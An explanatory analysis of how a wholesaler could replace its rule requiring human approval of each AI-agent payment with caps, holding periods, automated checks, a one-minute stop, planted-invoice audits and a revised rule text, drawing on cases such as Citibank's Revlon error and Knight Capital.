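The rule contains all three types of barrier that NHTSA found in its vehicle standards. It requires a human step, it relies on a person to establish that a payment is correct, and some of its terms are unclear.

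The wholesaler's rule is unclear about whether an "employee" who approves payments can be a contractor. In 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and accidentally sent them almost $900 million of its own money as well. Three people had approved the transaction, and two of them worked for an outside contractor, according to the court's findings in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021). The rule is also unclear about what "each payment" means, so if the agent puts 500 invoices into one file, an employee might approve them all with one click.

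The wholesaler cannot rewrite every rule that affects its payments. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), UK and EU law requires payment providers to apply strong customer authentication, usually two separate proofs of identity, when a user initiates an electronic payment. In a 2026 consultation, the UK government acknowledged that its payment regulations predate AI and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating. Until those provisions change, the wholesaler's bank may still ask a person to authenticate some payments, whatever the board decides.

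### What the approval is for

The board wants the approval step to serve four purposes. For each purpose, the board can keep the human control, drop it, limit it to some payments or replace it.

| Purpose | Option | What the new rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Limit and replace | A person reviews the riskiest payments, and software checks them all |
| Preventing fraud | Replace | Software compares bank details with a verified list, and payments wait a day |
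| Taking responsibility | Keep | A named manager answers for the agent's payments |
| Separating duties | Keep, with new wording | Nobody, and no system, checks its own work |

Software is good at catching some errors. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the mistake, and a third caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted it, according to Fortune (2025). A limit on the amount would have blocked the credit immediately.

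Fraud is common enough to need its own control. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 76% of US organisations surveyed had faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a think tank commentary from December 2026, warns that fraudsters can now fool the AI instead of the person who uses it. But an employee may also miss a changed account number on a convincing invoice, so checking the number against verified bank details is a better control than adding another human reviewer.

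Responsibility has to stay with a person. US officials who certify federal payments may have to repay improper ones themselves, and GAO points out that automating the process does not change this liability. Personal repayment would be too harsh for the wholesaler's manager, who cannot read 2,000 invoices a day. But it is fair to hold the manager responsible for the controls if the manager also has the power to tighten them.

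The U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies* is a useful model for separation of duties. It bars officials who pay out money from auditing vouchers they are responsible for. The wholesaler needs to extend that idea to software, so that one copy of an agent cannot check a payment that another copy prepared.

### The first draft

Suppose the 20 largest payments average $100,000 and the other 1,980 average $1,000. A person who reviews only those 20, which are 1% of the payments, then covers about half the money. The defence payment service calculated that its review team could cover over 53% of the money, instead of 6.5%, by examining large vouchers and a sample of the rest.

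The board's first draft has six clauses:

1. **Cap.** Without a person's approval, the agent may send no more than $300,000 in any 60 minutes.
2. **Approval.** Each day an approver decides on the 20 payments that are largest or irreversible, with 15 minutes for each.
3. **Automated check.** Separate software blocks any payment that duplicates another, differs from the order or goes to an unverified bank account.
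4. **Holding period.** Every payment waits 24 hours before the money leaves.
5. **Responsible person.** A named manager answers for the agent's payments and can lower the cap or refuse a payment.
6. **Stop.** The manager can halt all payments within one minute, from an account the agent cannot use.

The cap of $300,000 an hour is based on the loss the board will accept. If every payment went wrong and the manager stopped the agent within an hour, the wholesaler would lose at most that amount. Payments that nobody approves total about $2 million a day, or $250,000 an hour over eight hours, so the cap leaves some room above the average.

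The US market access rule uses similar controls. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires brokers to block orders that exceed a total limit, that are too large individually or "over a short period of time", or that look like duplicates. Brokers must keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control".

The approver's 20 reviews take five hours, slightly less time than the ten-second checks. The estimate of the software's effect assumes that 60% of faults are of the three kinds it checks for, and that it blocks nearly all of these and none of the others. The table assumes that faults are equally common in large and small payments, that the wholesaler recovers nothing, and that nobody catches a fault during the holding period.

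| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Faulty payments that get through | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment, 90 seconds each | 50 | 4 | $8,000 |
| Every payment, 10 seconds each | 5.6 | 8 | $16,000 |
| First draft | 5 | About 4 | $6,000 to $8,000 |

The upper figure for the draft applies if an approver with 15 minutes still catches only 60% of faults, and the lower one applies if the approver catches 80%. So even if the extra time doesn't help, the draft does about as well as the 50-hour review.

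Whether the old rule or the draft costs less depends on which losses the board counts. Under GAO's manual, agencies compare the cost of examining every voucher with the cost of examining a sample plus the expected losses on the unexamined vouchers. At $40 an hour, the old rule's 50-hour review would cost $2,000 a day. The draft would cost about $4,200, with $200 in wages and $4,000 in losses on payments no person saw. The old rule costs less by that formula only because the formula leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. With those errors included, the old rule costs about $10,000 a day and the draft at most $8,200.

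### The test

The wholesaler's auditors should test the software by sending unannounced faulty invoices through the usual channels. The invoices should look like the real ones the wholesaler receives, but the bank accounts on them should secretly belong to the wholesaler, so that it gets back any money it pays out.

If the software catches all of 300 faulty invoices, the auditors can claim by the 3/*n* rule that it misses fewer than about 1%. If they send 100 of each of the three kinds, that claim holds only for the mixture, and the limit for each kind alone is about 3%. If the software misses one invoice, they need about 475 in total to support the 1% claim. They should set the number of invoices before testing, because a tester who keeps adding invoices until the software passes will eventually pass a bad system.

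The approver is harder to test because they see only 20 payments a day. Three hundred planted invoices would swamp the real ones and make faults seem common. The auditors could instead plant one a week, which would take about a year to reach 50. If the approver misses no more than five of those, the true miss rate is probably below 20%. Until then, the board should plan on the $8,000 figure.

### Changing over

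The old rule should stay in force while the wholesaler tries out the new controls. The board could grant a 90-day exemption for up to 200 payments a day, each below $1,000 and to a supplier the wholesaler has paid before. Even if all 200 went wrong, the wholesaler would lose less than $200,000 in a day. The exemption would end early if the agent's model changed without a new test, or if faulty payments cost more than $10,000 in a week.

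Before anyone moves to other work, the auditors should also check the 60% figure by planting faulty invoices among the payments that employees still approve. If the software passes its test and losses stay below the limit, the board adopts the new rule. Otherwise, the exemption expires.

The rule also needs a clause on when to review it. The market access rule requires a review at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Annual reviews may be too infrequent for an agent, so the wholesaler should also review its rule whenever the model changes, daily payments rise by half, or a single fault costs more than $50,000.

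### Attacking the draft

**Someone could split a payment.** On an ordinary day, the smallest of the 20 payments that reach the approver is about $25,000. A thief who wants $200,000 can send ten invoices for $20,000 each, and the approver will see none of them. The cap would not help, because $200,000 is below it. The rule should therefore require approval for any payment that takes a supplier's seven-day total above $25,000. The thief might then invent ten suppliers, so the first payment to any new bank account should also need approval.

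The number 20 has no good basis, because it came from the five hours the wholesaler was willing to pay for. When the defence payment service asked to use sampling for vouchers up to $500,000, GAO refused, partly because the threshold seemed to be based on the available staff instead of an acceptable level of risk and error. The wholesaler should set a fixed threshold of $25,000 and send every larger payment to an approver, however many payments that is. It should also limit each approver to 20 decisions a day, so that busy days delay payments instead of hurrying reviews.

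"Irreversible" is also too vague. Citibank asked for its money back the day after the Revlon mistake, but recipients of more than $500 million refused. A court initially let them keep it, and Citibank won on appeal in 2022. Almost any bank transfer could turn out to be irreversible, so the final text refers to payment amounts and new accounts instead.

**The approvers could all make the same mistake.** All three people who approved the Revlon payment wrongly believed that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, but the bank's manual required filling in three fields. A fourth approver with the same belief would not have caught the error. A warning appeared that money would leave the bank, but it didn't include the amount.

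Software can also miss the kinds of error that people miss. In the experiment reported in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 errors. Two checking programs found very few, and did relatively well on the same kinds of error as the people. Those programs are old, but the wholesaler should still measure how often its own checks miss the same faults. Its software should work from the original orders and bank details, not the agent's summary, and the approver's last screen should show the amount and the recipient.

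**Nobody may be watching the holding period.** In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight lost over $460 million. According to the US securities regulator, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them (SEC, 2013). A 24-hour holding period would be just as useless if the only safeguard were a list of 1,980 payments that someone was supposed to read.

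At Citibank, a routine comparison of expected and actual payments revealed the Revlon mistake the next morning, after the money had gone. The wholesaler should run its comparison during the wait and release a payment only if the comparison has finished and cleared it. If the software crashes or nobody answers an alert, the payment stays on hold. Suppliers will complain about late payments, so the manager will learn that something is wrong.

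**The cap could stop working without anyone noticing.** Knight had limits on its overall exposure but had not linked them to the account that received the trades. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, tells firms to make sure temporarily raised limits return to their old values. The wholesaler's cap should therefore cover every account the agent can use, and any increase should end the same day.

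The software still does not look for 40% of faults, such as a bill for work that nobody did. In *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling*, GAO was willing to let another agency sample utility invoices above the usual limit, but it wanted the sample to cover everything that did not get a full audit, with more attention to riskier invoices. That extra attention matters a lot here, because auditors who picked 20 of the wholesaler's unapproved payments at random each week would find a faulty one only about once every 25 weeks. They should concentrate on new suppliers and on services, which leave no delivery record to check.

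### The old and new texts

| Subject | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An employee must approve each payment an AI agent makes. | An approver must decide on any payment that is above $25,000, takes a supplier's seven-day total above $25,000, or goes to a new bank account. No approver may decide on more than 20 payments a day. The final screen must show the amount and recipient. |
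| Automated check | None | Software must compare every payment with the original order and verified bank details, and block duplicates and mismatches. |
| Separation of duties | None | No person or system may check or approve a payment it prepared. Copies of one model count as one system. |
| Holding period | None | Every payment must wait 24 hours. It may leave only after the automated check has cleared it and someone has resolved any alert. |
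| Cap | None | Across all accounts, the agent may send no more than $300,000 in unapproved payments in any 60 minutes. Any increase ends the same day. |
| Responsibility | None | A named manager answers for these controls and may lower the cap, refuse any payment or stop the agent. |
| Stop | None | The manager must be able to halt all payments, including those waiting, within one minute. The agent must have no access to the stop, the cap or the automated check. |
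| Testing | None | Auditors must plant faulty invoices without notice, publish the miss rates to the board, and examine 20 unapproved payments a week, chosen by risk. |
| Review | None | The board must review this rule every year, and whenever the model changes, daily payments rise by half or one fault costs more than $50,000. |

The repairs add some work. If new accounts and seven-day totals bring the number of approvals to 28 a day, reviewing them takes seven hours, and the weekly sample adds about one more. That is still less than a sixth of the time the old rule required. But a firm whose agent makes only 20 payments a day could keep the old rule, because reviewing each payment for 15 minutes would take five hours.
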